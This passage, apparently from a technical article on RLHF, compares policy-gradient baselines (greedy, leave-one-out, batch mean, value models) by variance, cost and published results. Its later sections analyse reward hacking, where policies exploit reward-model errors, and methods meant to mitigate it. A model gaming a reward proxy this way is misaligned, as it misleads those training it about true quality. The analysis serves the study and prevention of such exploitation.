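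The comparison with GRPO can't isolate the baseline's effect, because SPO also uses more distinct prompts per batch, samples medium-difficulty prompts more often and normalises differently. SPO also beat A*-PO, whose baseline stays fixed during training, but A*-PO's stored values estimate what an optimal policy under a KL penalty would earn. The two methods' values therefore differ in what they estimate as well as in how old they are.

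### Stale baselines

Suppose the stored value for a prompt is 0.2, but the policy has improved and now averages 0.8. If its rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than 99% of responses get a positive advantage. Even a response with a below-average reward of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3, so the update makes it more likely. The expected gradient is unchanged, as with any valid baseline, but the average squared advantage is 0.04 + 0.6² = 0.40, ten times what it would be with an up-to-date baseline of 0.8. If ‖S‖² is unrelated to the reward, the variance of the gradient estimate rises at least tenfold.

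A stale baseline can be better by accident if ‖S‖² and the reward are strongly related. For example, if there are only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the success rate is 0.8, then b* is 0.2. A policy that can produce many different correct answers is unlikely to be close to this special case.

SPO's estimates adjust slowly after a sudden change. Each new reward closes about 1/25 to 1/8 of the gap on average, so halving the gap takes roughly 5 to 17 visits to the prompt. SPO samples prompts with estimates near 0 least often, so their estimates can stay out of date the longest. Normalisation offsets part of the problem because subtracting the batch mean from the advantages removes the error if all stored values are too low by the same amount.

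Two common features of PPO, setting λ below 1 and clipping, can turn staleness into bias. When λ is below 1, outdated predictions not only serve as the baseline but also replace part of the observed reward. Clipping, which SPO also uses, stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has moved past a limit, so the changes that a wrong baseline adds may no longer cancel out. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made little difference.

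## Comparing baselines at equal cost and choosing one

Most published comparisons give each method the same number of prompts. This favours baselines that need several responses per prompt, because the policy then generates more text and usually trains on more of it. A fair comparison has to count the responses the policy generates, the responses it trains on and the models held in memory.

### Greedy against leave-one-out in image captioning

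The cleanest comparison comes from image captioning. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) compares the greedy and leave-one-out baselines on four networks trained on COCO, a standard dataset of captioned images, with CIDEr as the reward. Both methods trained on five sampled captions per image and differed only in the baseline. The greedy baseline required generating a sixth caption, so leave-one-out took slightly less compute.

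| Network | CIDEr, greedy | CIDEr, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

CIDEr was both the reward and the test score, so the table shows how well each run optimised its reward, but not which captions people would prefer. With longer training and a larger batch, the gap for UpDown narrowed from 1.2 to 0.7 points. Luo repeated this longer run from five pretrained models, and leave-one-out scored higher each time, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

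Luo also replaced the greedy caption with one separately sampled caption, which lowered UpDown's score from 122.7 to 122.1. By the earlier break-even calculation, a greedy reward between half and one standard deviation from b* would explain both results, but a 0.6-point difference in a single comparison is weak evidence.

To measure the variance, Luo ran the saved model from each epoch on the training set and recorded the gradient of every batch. He computed the variance of each parameter's gradient across batches and averaged the results over all parameters. Leave-one-out had the lower variance throughout. If he measured each method on its own saved models, as the description suggests, part of the difference could come from the models rather than the baselines.

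### Chat and summarisation with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the best-known comparison for RLHF in 2024. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the TL;DR summaries and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on the HH dialogues. In each of these three settings, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers. The table adds the results for four samples to the win rates given earlier.

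| Method | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 |
| Running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Leave-one-out, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| Leave-one-out, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Using four samples instead of two gained 3.7 points on TL;DR but required twice as many responses per prompt. On HH with Pythia, four samples did worse than two. If the judgements for the two methods were independent, each of these differences would have a standard error of about 2 points, so neither is conclusive. Averaged over the three settings, doubling the samples gained only 0.6 points.

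The gap between the running average and two samples is much larger, at 6.7 points. Theory suggests that two samples do better mostly because their baseline removes the variance caused by differences between prompts. With the same number of prompts per step, two samples with a leave-one-out baseline have about the same variance as one sample with the exact expected reward as its baseline. Going from two samples to four cuts the remaining sampling variance to about a third, but this made little difference to the win rates.

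Ahmadian and colleagues equalised the sampling when they compared leave-one-out with RAFT, which trains only on the best of the k responses. Leave-one-out did better in every setting for both values of k. In the Pythia runs, leave-one-out with two samples matched or exceeded the test reward of RAFT with four. Training on every response seems to use the samples better than discarding most of them.

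All of these win rates come from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, and the comparisons used GPT-4 instead of human judges. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how well GPT-4's judgements matched human ones.

A 2025 comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests a different conclusion. They started from an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to about 700,000 preference pairs and trained on 20,000 prompts. They tested on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests.

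| Method | Generated per prompt | Trained on per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, batch mean | 1 | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| Greedy (ReMax) | 2 | 1 | 45.1 | 805 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 4 | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |

For each pass through the prompts, REINFORCE++ generated 20,000 responses and GRPO generated 80,000, yet their scores were practically equal. This is surprising if the prompt offsets were large, because the batch mean that REINFORCE++ uses doesn't remove them.

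The table is weak evidence about the baselines themselves, though. The baselines of RLOO and GRPO are equivalent up to the learning rate, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also notes, so the 2.2 points between the two methods must come from something else. Possible causes include chance, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the placement of the KL penalty and the clipping, which Lambert lists as the main practical differences. ReMax and RLOO are only 0.5 points apart, and REINFORCE++ is only 2.1 points ahead of RLOO. GRPO and REINFORCE++ have similar scores, but GRPO reached its score with a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

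### Tests with rule-based rewards

Hu and colleagues also compared their method, REINFORCE++, with GRPO on tasks where a program checks the answer, sampling several responses per prompt for both. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7 and was ahead on all puzzles with four or more people. After training on mathematics problems, REINFORCE++ scored 21.04% against 18.96% on AIME 2024 and 60.47% against 59.22% on AMC 2023. GRPO scored higher on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training data, with 73% against 72%. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 GPU-hours and found normalising over the batch slightly better than normalising within each prompt's group.

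These tests change the normalisation, so they don't isolate the baseline either. Huang and colleagues did measure gradients with several baselines, and found almost the same relative noise for the greedy baseline as for leave-one-out.

Results obtained with rewards of 0 or 1 carry over poorly to learned reward models. With such rewards, the average rewards of two prompts differ by at most 1, and the difference reflects how hard the prompts are. A learned reward model can add a different offset to the rewards for each prompt, and the differences between these offsets have no such limit.

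### What ReMax saves compared with PPO

PPO keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model. Greedy, leave-one-out and running-average baselines don't need the value model. Dropping it saves more than a quarter of the memory, because the value model is trained and so also needs space for its gradients and optimiser state. Li and colleagues estimate in the ReMax paper that the value model accounts for about half of PPO's GPU memory with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

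Version 4 of their paper gives timings for Llama-2-7B on 80 GB A800 GPUs. Offloading means moving the optimiser's state out of GPU memory, which saves space but slows each step. The last column covers one pass through 33,000 samples.

| GPUs | Method | Offloading | Largest batch | Generation per step | Backward pass per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | No | Out of memory | | | |
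| 4 | ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 4 | PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 1 | PPO | Yes | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | ReMax | Yes | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

Li and colleagues report a speed-up of about 1.6 for ReMax over PPO, but only PPO used offloading. That comparison is reasonable for someone with exactly these four GPUs. When both methods use offloading, the speed-up is about 1.4 on one GPU or four.

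They also estimate that if generating one response takes time g and a backward pass through one model takes time h, PPO takes g + 2h per step and ReMax takes 2g + h, so ReMax is faster only if generation is quicker than the backward pass. In the run without offloading, g was about 4.6 seconds and h was 4.0. By this formula, PPO would have taken 12.6 seconds per step and ReMax 13.2, if PPO had fitted in memory. ReMax's advantage on four GPUs therefore comes from saving memory, not computation.

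Version 3, from December 2023, made stronger claims. It reported a 2.1x speed-up on A100 GPUs and a 63.6% win rate for ReMax against PPO, as judged by GPT-4. Version 4 instead compares each method with the instruction-tuned starting model. ReMax improved on that model by 31.4 points, more than PPO or DPO (a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model). In version 4's training curves, ReMax and PPO reach similar rewards.

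The direct win rate against PPO is more informative, but it isn't evidence for the greedy baseline in particular, because PPO also replaces part of the observed reward with predictions. That seems to have hurt PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

### Whether variance matters for a pretrained model

The two groups disagree about how much of a problem variance is. Li and colleagues blamed noisy gradients for the failure of plain REINFORCE on OPT-1.3B. They argue that REINFORCE worked in earlier, smaller language applications, but that the randomness of token generation becomes a problem in large models. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's bad reputation to experiments that started from random or weak models, and argue that a strong pretrained model produces fairly stable gradients. In 2025, Xu and Ding still called high variance a significant drawback of REINFORCE.

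Differences in setup explain much of the conflict. Li and colleagues' failed run used raw rewards with no baseline, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters, and all their REINFORCE-style runs subtracted a running average, a learned value or other samples' rewards. Their experiment with λ tested biased variance reduction, not training on raw rewards.

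The two claims concern different factors in the excess variance, (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²]. Ahmadian and colleagues' argument depends on E[‖S‖²] being small, which it is when the policy is nearly certain of most tokens. But pretraining the policy doesn't bring b closer to b*. If the reward model scores a prompt's responses around −10, updates without a baseline are scaled by about −10, however good the policy is. Li and colleagues attribute the variance to differences in reward scale between prompts, such as a request for a short story and a question about New Zealand's capital.

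So Ahmadian and colleagues are probably right that reducing variance isn't worth the added bias when the policy is already strong, and Li and colleagues are right that raw rewards need a baseline. It is less clear whether each prompt needs its own baseline. The 6.7-point gap between the running average and two samples suggests that it does, but REINFORCE++ did well with a batch mean. These results may conflict because the reward models differed in how much their average scores varied from prompt to prompt.

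The evidence on variance is also indirect. Li and colleagues measured the gradient's size instead of its variance, because storing many gradients takes too much memory. A gradient can be large because of noise or because the true gradient is large, and once two runs have diverged, their true gradients differ. A direct test would freeze one pretrained policy and compare the gradient's variance under raw rewards, a constant baseline and a separate baseline for each prompt.

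### Dividing a budget of 512 responses

Suppose each training step can generate 512 responses. The program could use 512 prompts with one sample each, 256 prompts with one sample and a greedy response each, or 128 prompts with four samples each. The best split depends on three quantities:

- σ is the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt.
- τ is the standard deviation of the average reward from prompt to prompt.
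- d is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the greedy reward and the prompt's average reward.

We assume that ‖S‖² is unrelated to the reward and has the same average for every prompt, and we ignore terms in the squared length of the true gradient, which are usually small. The unit in the table is the variance of the gradient estimate from 512 sampled responses when their expected rewards are known exactly. For the greedy row, we also assume d = 0.6σ.

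| Split | Trained on | Formula | τ = 0.3σ | τ = σ | τ = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 prompts, one sample, batch mean | 512 | 1 + τ²/σ² | 1.09 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 256 prompts, one sample plus greedy | 256 | 2(1 + d²/σ²) | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 256 prompts, two samples | 512 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 128 prompts, four samples | 512 | 4/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

One sample per prompt is best if τ is below about 0.58σ. Above that, four samples are better. The greedy split never has lower variance than two samples per prompt, even if the greedy reward equals the expected reward exactly, because it trains on only half of the responses it generates.

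The greedy baseline saves backward passes. At the speeds of the ReMax run without offloading, it would take about 35 seconds and the other splits about 46, assuming time grows in proportion to the number of responses. In 46 seconds, the greedy baseline could handle 334 prompts, which lowers its variance from 2.72 to 2.08. Its variance would then be lower than with two samples per prompt if d were below about 0.55σ, but still higher than with four. The greedy baseline compares better when backward passes are slower.

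Using fewer prompts adds variance that the table leaves out. The true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, with variance D, and no baseline removes this source of noise. With k samples per prompt, it adds kD/512 to the variance of the update. The best k for a leave-one-out baseline is then roughly 1 + √(σ²E[‖S‖²]/D), which is about 4 if D is a tenth of σ²E[‖S‖²] and 11 if it is a hundredth. In the first case, one sample per prompt gives lower variance than four as long as τ is below 0.8σ, compared with 0.58σ when D is ignored.

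### A procedure for choosing

**1. Response counts.** The comparison starts with how many responses per prompt each candidate generates, how many it trains on, and whether it needs a value model. Timing a generation pass and a backward pass on the actual hardware shows whether the greedy baseline's savings matter, since that depends on the ratio of the two times.

**2. Measure the spread of rewards.** Generate eight samples and one greedy response from the starting policy for each of about 200 prompts. This produces about 1,800 responses, as many as three to four training steps would. If the training reward will include the KL penalty, include it in these rewards too.

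The average variance within the groups of eight is an estimate of σ². The variance of the 200 group means overestimates τ² because each mean contains sampling noise, and subtracting σ²/8 corrects for this. The same correction, applied to the average squared gap between the greedy reward and the group mean, gives d².

Suppose the within-prompt variance σ² is 1.2, the variance of the group means is 2.35 and the average squared greedy gap is 0.51. Subtracting σ²/8, which is 0.15, from the last two gives τ² = 2.2 and d² = 0.36. The formulas in the table then give 2.83 for one sample per prompt, 2.60 for the greedy split, 2 for two samples and 1.33 for four.

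**3. Compare gradient variance on a frozen checkpoint.** The formulas assume that ‖S‖² is unrelated to the reward, which may be false. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for training on responses from several versions of the policy at once, calls the gradient norms of individual responses generally impractical to compute, but this test doesn't need them. Draw two independent batches from the frozen policy and compute their gradients, g₁ and g₂, without updating the model or clipping the gradients. Half of ‖g₁ − g₂‖² is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one batch's gradient, and the dot product of g₁ and g₂ is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient's squared length. Both estimates are noisy, so average them over many pairs.

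A fair comparison uses the same sampled responses for every baseline that needs the same number of them, so that chance affects them all alike. It also divides the variance of each baseline's gradient estimate by the squared length of that estimate's expected value. Without this step, the group mean with two samples would appear to have a quarter of leave-one-out's variance, only because it halves every update.

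**4. Choosing a baseline and testing it in training.** One sample with a batch mean is enough if τ is small compared with σ. Hu and colleagues also recommend it for general chat and for tasks where it is difficult to score several responses to a prompt. If τ is large, a value model or a stored estimate can still make one sample per prompt worthwhile. Its typical prediction error then replaces τ in the formula, so it has to predict a prompt's average reward to within about 0.58σ to beat four samples. If neither is that accurate, leave-one-out with about four samples is a sensible default. The greedy baseline is mainly useful when backward passes take a lot of compute and d is small.

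The best two candidates should be compared in short training runs with the same KL penalty, normalisation and number of generated responses, using several random seeds. People, or at least a judge other than the reward model, should rate the results. The measurements are worth repeating partway through training because the spread of rewards can change. In Li and colleagues' Llama-2-7B run, the rewards in a batch spanned 21.5 points at first and about 15.7 after one epoch.

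## What a baseline does to errors in the reward model

A less noisy gradient makes the policy follow the reward model's scores more closely, whether or not those scores are right. To see what happens to the mistakes, split the score of response y to prompt x into three parts:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y).

Here q is true quality, c is the prompt offset and e is an error that varies between responses. The split is unique if c(x) is defined as the reward model's average error on the starting model's responses to x, so that e averages zero over them. Over-optimisation then means the policy moves towards responses with a high e.

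A baseline computed from responses to the same prompt contains the same c(x), so the advantage is

r(x,y) − b = [q(x,y) − q̄] + [e(x,y) − ē],

where q̄ and ē are averages over the baseline's responses. The offset is gone, but differences in error between responses remain. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the expected update is

E[(r − b)S] = ∇E[q] + ∇E[e],

because a baseline that is independent of the sampled response adds no bias. The second term is the pull towards the reward model's errors, and b appears nowhere in it. A valid baseline therefore neither causes the exploitation of errors nor cures it.

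Errors of the second kind can be large. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired similar questions, such as one about the primary colours of additive colour models and one about those of subtractive models, and tested whether reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer above the other question's answer. The models did so 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so no baseline could correct these rankings. When the answer stayed the same and the prompt changed, the models scored 49.4%, which is less surprising because that comparison includes two different offsets. These are small models from 2023 and deliberately hard pairs, but the errors also affected fine-tuning, since policies tuned with a more consistent reward model gave more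 useful answers.

### An error shared with the baseline

If the sampled response and the baseline's responses contain the same error, the error cancels in that response's advantage but still affects the average gradient. Suppose a prompt has an honest answer with a quality of 1 and no error, and an exploiting answer with a quality of 0 and an error of 2. The reward model scores them 1 and 2. The policy already gives the exploiting answer with probability 0.99, and its only parameter is the log-odds of giving that answer.

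| Baseline | b | Update if the exploiting answer is drawn (99%) | Update if the honest answer is drawn (1%) | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 | −0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Greedy reward | 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Score of the starting model's honest answer | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |

With the greedy baseline, 99 draws out of 100 change nothing, and the remaining draw pushes the policy hard towards exploitation. With the fixed reference baseline, nearly every draw gives a small push. The average push is 0.0099 with either baseline, while the gradient of true quality is −0.0099.

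A baseline can affect how soon the policy exploits errors in the reward model. If lower variance lets the policy learn faster, the policy will also start exploiting those errors in fewer steps. Two runs with different baselines can therefore differ in true quality after the same number of steps, even though both optimize the same objective.

### Random noise is an easier test

Ahmadian and colleagues compared how reward noise affects training with the leave-one-out baseline and with RAFT. They added normally distributed noise to each score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1, 3 or 5. The noise lowered the training reward for both methods, but much more for RAFT when σ was 3 or 5.

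The expected update stays the same because the added noise ε does not depend on the content of the response, so E[εS] = 0, as for a random baseline. Under leave-one-out, the noise raises the average squared advantage by σ²k/(k−1), which is 50 for two samples and σ = 5.

RAFT lacks this protection because noise can make it pick the wrong response to train on. If the original scores are normally distributed with standard deviation v, noise multiplies the average advantage of the selected response by v/√(v² + σ²). For v = 2, that factor is 0.89, 0.55 and 0.37 at the three noise levels. In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce the expected update by about the same factor.

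A trained reward model, however, is a fixed network that normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors repeat. Random noise with σ = 5 averages out to about ±0.16 over 1,000 responses that contain a certain phrase. But if the reward model adds 0.5 points for the phrase, the average bonus stays at 0.5, and the policy can learn to use the phrase everywhere. Ahmadian and colleagues say they didn't study over-optimisation. A harder test would add a fixed bonus for some feature unrelated to quality and measure how fast runs with different baselines adopt that feature.

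### The claim for contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, argue that a fixed reference baseline makes training robust to the reward model's errors, as well as reducing variance. Before reinforcement learning, they sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtract the average of these scores, g(x), from the reward of each new response to that prompt. They argue that this penalises the reward model's uncertainty.

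The subtraction itself can't cause the first two effects. The starting model's responses don't change, so subtracting g(x) lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and can't change which policy is best, just as a prompt offset can't.

The theoretical argument rests on a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1 and a single reference response. Let P be the share of responses that are truly good, f the chance that a bad response gets a reward of 1, and m the chance that a good one gets 0. The theorem assumes that the two rewards are independent given the true quality of the new response, and states that

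E[r − r_ref] = (1 − f − m) × Pr(r ≠ r_ref) × (2P − 1).

Shen and colleagues interpret the first factor as a penalty on uncertainty, because it shrinks as the error rates f and m grow. They interpret the last factor as giving less weight to difficult prompts.

The formula fails at the start of training. The policy is still the starting model, so both responses come from the same distribution and the average difference must be 0. But with a perfect reward model and P = 0.8, the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 ≈ 0.19. The proof assumes that the two rewards are equally likely to agree whether the new response is good or bad. In this example, they agree 80% of the time for good responses and 20% for bad ones. One line of the proof also uses f where its definitions call for m, so the formula requires equal error rates as well.

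A correct formula for the average wouldn't settle the matter either, because a prompt's average reward can shift without changing what the policy learns. The gradient does contain the factor that Shen and colleagues are interested in, but so does the gradient of plain PPO. Under their error model, E[r] = f + (1 − f − m)P, and therefore

∇E[r] = (1 − f − m) ∇P.

Where the reward model is unreliable, it separates good from bad responses less sharply, so those prompts already contribute less to the gradient without a baseline. This error model also assumes that the reward model overrates all bad responses to a prompt equally often. Exploitation happens because the reward model overrates some bad responses much more often than others.

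### The results against PPO

The experiments still show a gain from contrastive rewards. Shen and colleagues trained policies based on Llama 7B, with five reference responses per prompt in the main comparison. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The human-assisted results keep GPT-4's clear verdicts but replace its ties with judgments from three people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that contrastive rewards won, tied and lost against ordinary PPO.

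| Task | Human-assisted | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| HH, harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| HH, helpfulness | 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| TL;DR summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| PKU safety dialogues | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

The human-assisted figures for helpfulness come from the paper's separate experiment on the number of reference responses. The paper's main table lists 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0, which is probably a copying error because the same figures appear for the comparison against DPO on summaries. Using the separate experiment's figures reduces the margin from 23 points to 18.5. The human-assisted figures for summaries add up to 103.

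With about 100 prompts per task, the margins on the first three tasks have standard errors of 7 to 9 points, so these gains are probably real. Their size is less certain, because other judges gave different win rates. The public reward model UltraRM ranked the contrastive responses above PPO's in 54.4% of HH comparisons and 51.8% of PKU comparisons, while another, PairRM, did so in 77.2% and 76.3%. In a separate run with Mistral-7B, the two methods scored nearly the same on the chat benchmark MT-Bench (6.90 and 6.88), but jailbreak attacks succeeded less often against the contrastive version (4.3% against 11.6%).

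More reference responses generally helped. On helpfulness, the human-assisted margin over PPO was 2.9 points with one reference response, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. This fits the idea that a less noisy baseline trains the policy better. The results for summaries are hard to use because the paper reports gains of 3 and 15 points for one and three references, but the percentages beside them would be losses of that size if they follow the order used elsewhere in the table.

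### Where the gain could come from

Shen and colleagues rescale the contrastive reward by a factor λ (not the λ in GAE), the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive one. Their formulas don't apply λ to the KL penalty, so maximising λ(r − g) − β KL is the same as maximising r − (β/λ) KL, up to a constant. If the original reward averages 2 and the contrastive one 0.5, λ is 4 and the penalty is effectively a quarter as strong. Rescaling therefore moves the optimum, which subtracting g(x) can't do. The factor is also unstable early in training, when the contrastive reward averages close to 0, and it would reverse the sign of the reward if the two means had opposite signs.

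Their usual PPO code also divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards, and that removing the division improved the results. If the PPO runs in the comparison kept the division, part of the gain comes from dropping it.

Subtracting g(x) removes most of the differences between prompts that the value model would otherwise have to predict. When GAE's λ is below 1, the value model's errors bias the update, so making its predictions easier can change what the policy learns in practice.

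The paper lists a GAE λ of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so the two may be swapped. If the listed values are right, subtracting a positive constant from all the rewards for a prompt favours longer responses. Discounting shrinks a final reward more the later it arrives, so a response with a reward of 5 does better by ending early, and one with a reward of −5 does better by continuing.

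PPO's clipping can prevent the baseline's contributions from cancelling exactly, though clipping was rarely active in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs. Lower variance could also have let the contrastive runs get further in the same number of steps.

Shen and colleagues also found that contrastive rewards helped most on prompts they call challenging, where the starting model scored low. But a low average score can also come from the prompt offset, which a baseline from the same prompt removes. A cleaner test would train with a plain policy gradient, without clipping or a value model, and keep the reward scale and KL penalty the same across runs.

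### How division enlarges small errors

Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what the policy learns. The rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do the rewards 0.495, 0.5 and 0.505, which are 100 times closer together.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses division by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards by treating each reward as true utility plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt, it accounts for 4% of the average squared advantage on a prompt where true utility has a standard deviation of 1, and 99% on a prompt where the responses are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second prompt's advantages are small, so it has little effect on the gradient without the division. Dividing gives both prompts the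 same average squared advantage, even though the second prompt's advantages are almost entirely noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when rewards are noisy, the minimum variance of the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

Small differences that are random mostly slow training, but if they are systematic, the division can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 points whenever a response contains a bulleted list. A list lowers true quality by 1 point on 40% of prompts and makes no difference on the other 60%. The policy has a single tendency to use lists across all prompts, and half of the responses in each large group contain a list.

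| | List does harm (40% of prompts) | List makes no difference (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a response with a list, group mean only | −0.495 | 0.005 | −0.195 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The policy learns to avoid lists when only the group mean is subtracted, but after the division it learns to use them everywhere, which lowers quality by 0.4 points compared with never using them.

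Division also singles out the rare response that doesn't exploit an error. In a group of eight, suppose seven responses exploit an error and score 2, while an honest one scores 1. The leave-one-out advantage of the honest response is −1, and each exploiting response gets 0.14. After subtracting the group mean and dividing, they get −2.65 and 0.38. If the exploit were worth only 0.01 points, the leave-one-out advantage would fall to −0.01, but the normalised one would still be −2.65. (Software that uses k−1 in the standard deviation gives −2.47, the size that *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives for a single odd response among eight.)

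The limit on normalised advantages (1.73 in a group of four) can also help, because it caps the effect of rare, very large errors, although dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies small, common ones.

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation has only a minor effect on near-ties. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that the standard deviation in a group of eight lies between 0.354 and 0.535 whenever the rewards differ, so the division changes the relative weights of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of a reward model's scores has no such lower limit. This may be why *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that the division had little effect on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, but that removing it improved results when the rewards were dense and noisy.

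Two other papers describe the same problem with graded scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared training with and without the division, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and another language model as the judge. The reward, which is only a proxy, rose faster and peaked higher without the division. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the enlarged differences an "illusory advantage" and blames them for reward hacking in image generation, where similar images get almost identical scores.

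*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives more direct evidence of harm. Its experiments gave agents that rarely succeed a small extra reward for correct predictions. When every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, so all the variation comes from the small reward, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that variation to the same scale as in any other group. Training collapsed with this division but not when only the mean was subtracted.

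The division can also change where training ends. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a reward with a diversity bonus that should leave two answers in use. For groups of four, the theory predicts a final probability for one answer of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division gave that answer a final probability of 0.695.

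Normalising over the whole batch avoids most of this, since a group with small differences then keeps small advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) still uses groups, but assesses each response twice and uses the two assessments to estimate how reliable its score is. It gives unreliable scores less weight in the baseline and shrinks the advantages of groups with unreliable scores. Only shrinking the advantages can change the expected update the way a weaker reward would, because the reweighting changes just the baseline, provided it leaves out the response being judged.

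### Bending the difference from a reference answer

Subtracting a reference score matters more if a nonlinear function follows. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward with

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)),

where σ is again the function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and y_ref is a response from the starting model. With several references, they average the results. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR).

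With a single reference, PAR keeps the order of responses to a prompt, so an exploiting answer that outscores an honest one still gets a higher reward. However, further gains add little once a response is well above the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Suppose one strategy beats the reference by 1 point on every prompt, while another exploits an error to gain 6 points on 30% of prompts and loses 1 point on the rest. PAR changes which strategy has the higher average reward.

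| Strategy | Average score difference | Average PAR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Occasional exploit | 1.1 | 0.49 |

The raw score favours the exploit, and so does the raw score minus any baseline. PAR favours the steady improvement.

The reference score has to be subtracted before σ is applied. For the earlier reward model that scores cooking answers around 2 and tax answers around −5, applying σ to the raw scores would make a small improvement count about 16 times as much on cooking as on tax. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, applying σ to uncentred scores did much worse than PAR, and one reference response worked about as well as ten.

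They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples, using a reward model with about 70% accuracy. The table shows results after one epoch. AlpacaEval is the length-corrected win rate (%) against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
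| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| log σ of the difference from a high reference score | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

In the raw-score run, the proxy reward kept rising while the responses became useless, which is a clear case of over-optimisation. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation didn't prevent this, which is what the theory predicts for a baseline combined with a change of scale. Clipping didn't prevent it either, perhaps because the clipping limits rise with the running mean.

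Saturation isn't the whole explanation, because rescaling by the minimum and maximum also worked well. At any given moment, this transform is linear, so it scales small and large gains by the same factor. But it keeps rewards between 0 and 1, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the raw reward at 5 reduced the exploitation. In a second epoch, the win rate fell with minimum-maximum rescaling but held up with PAR.

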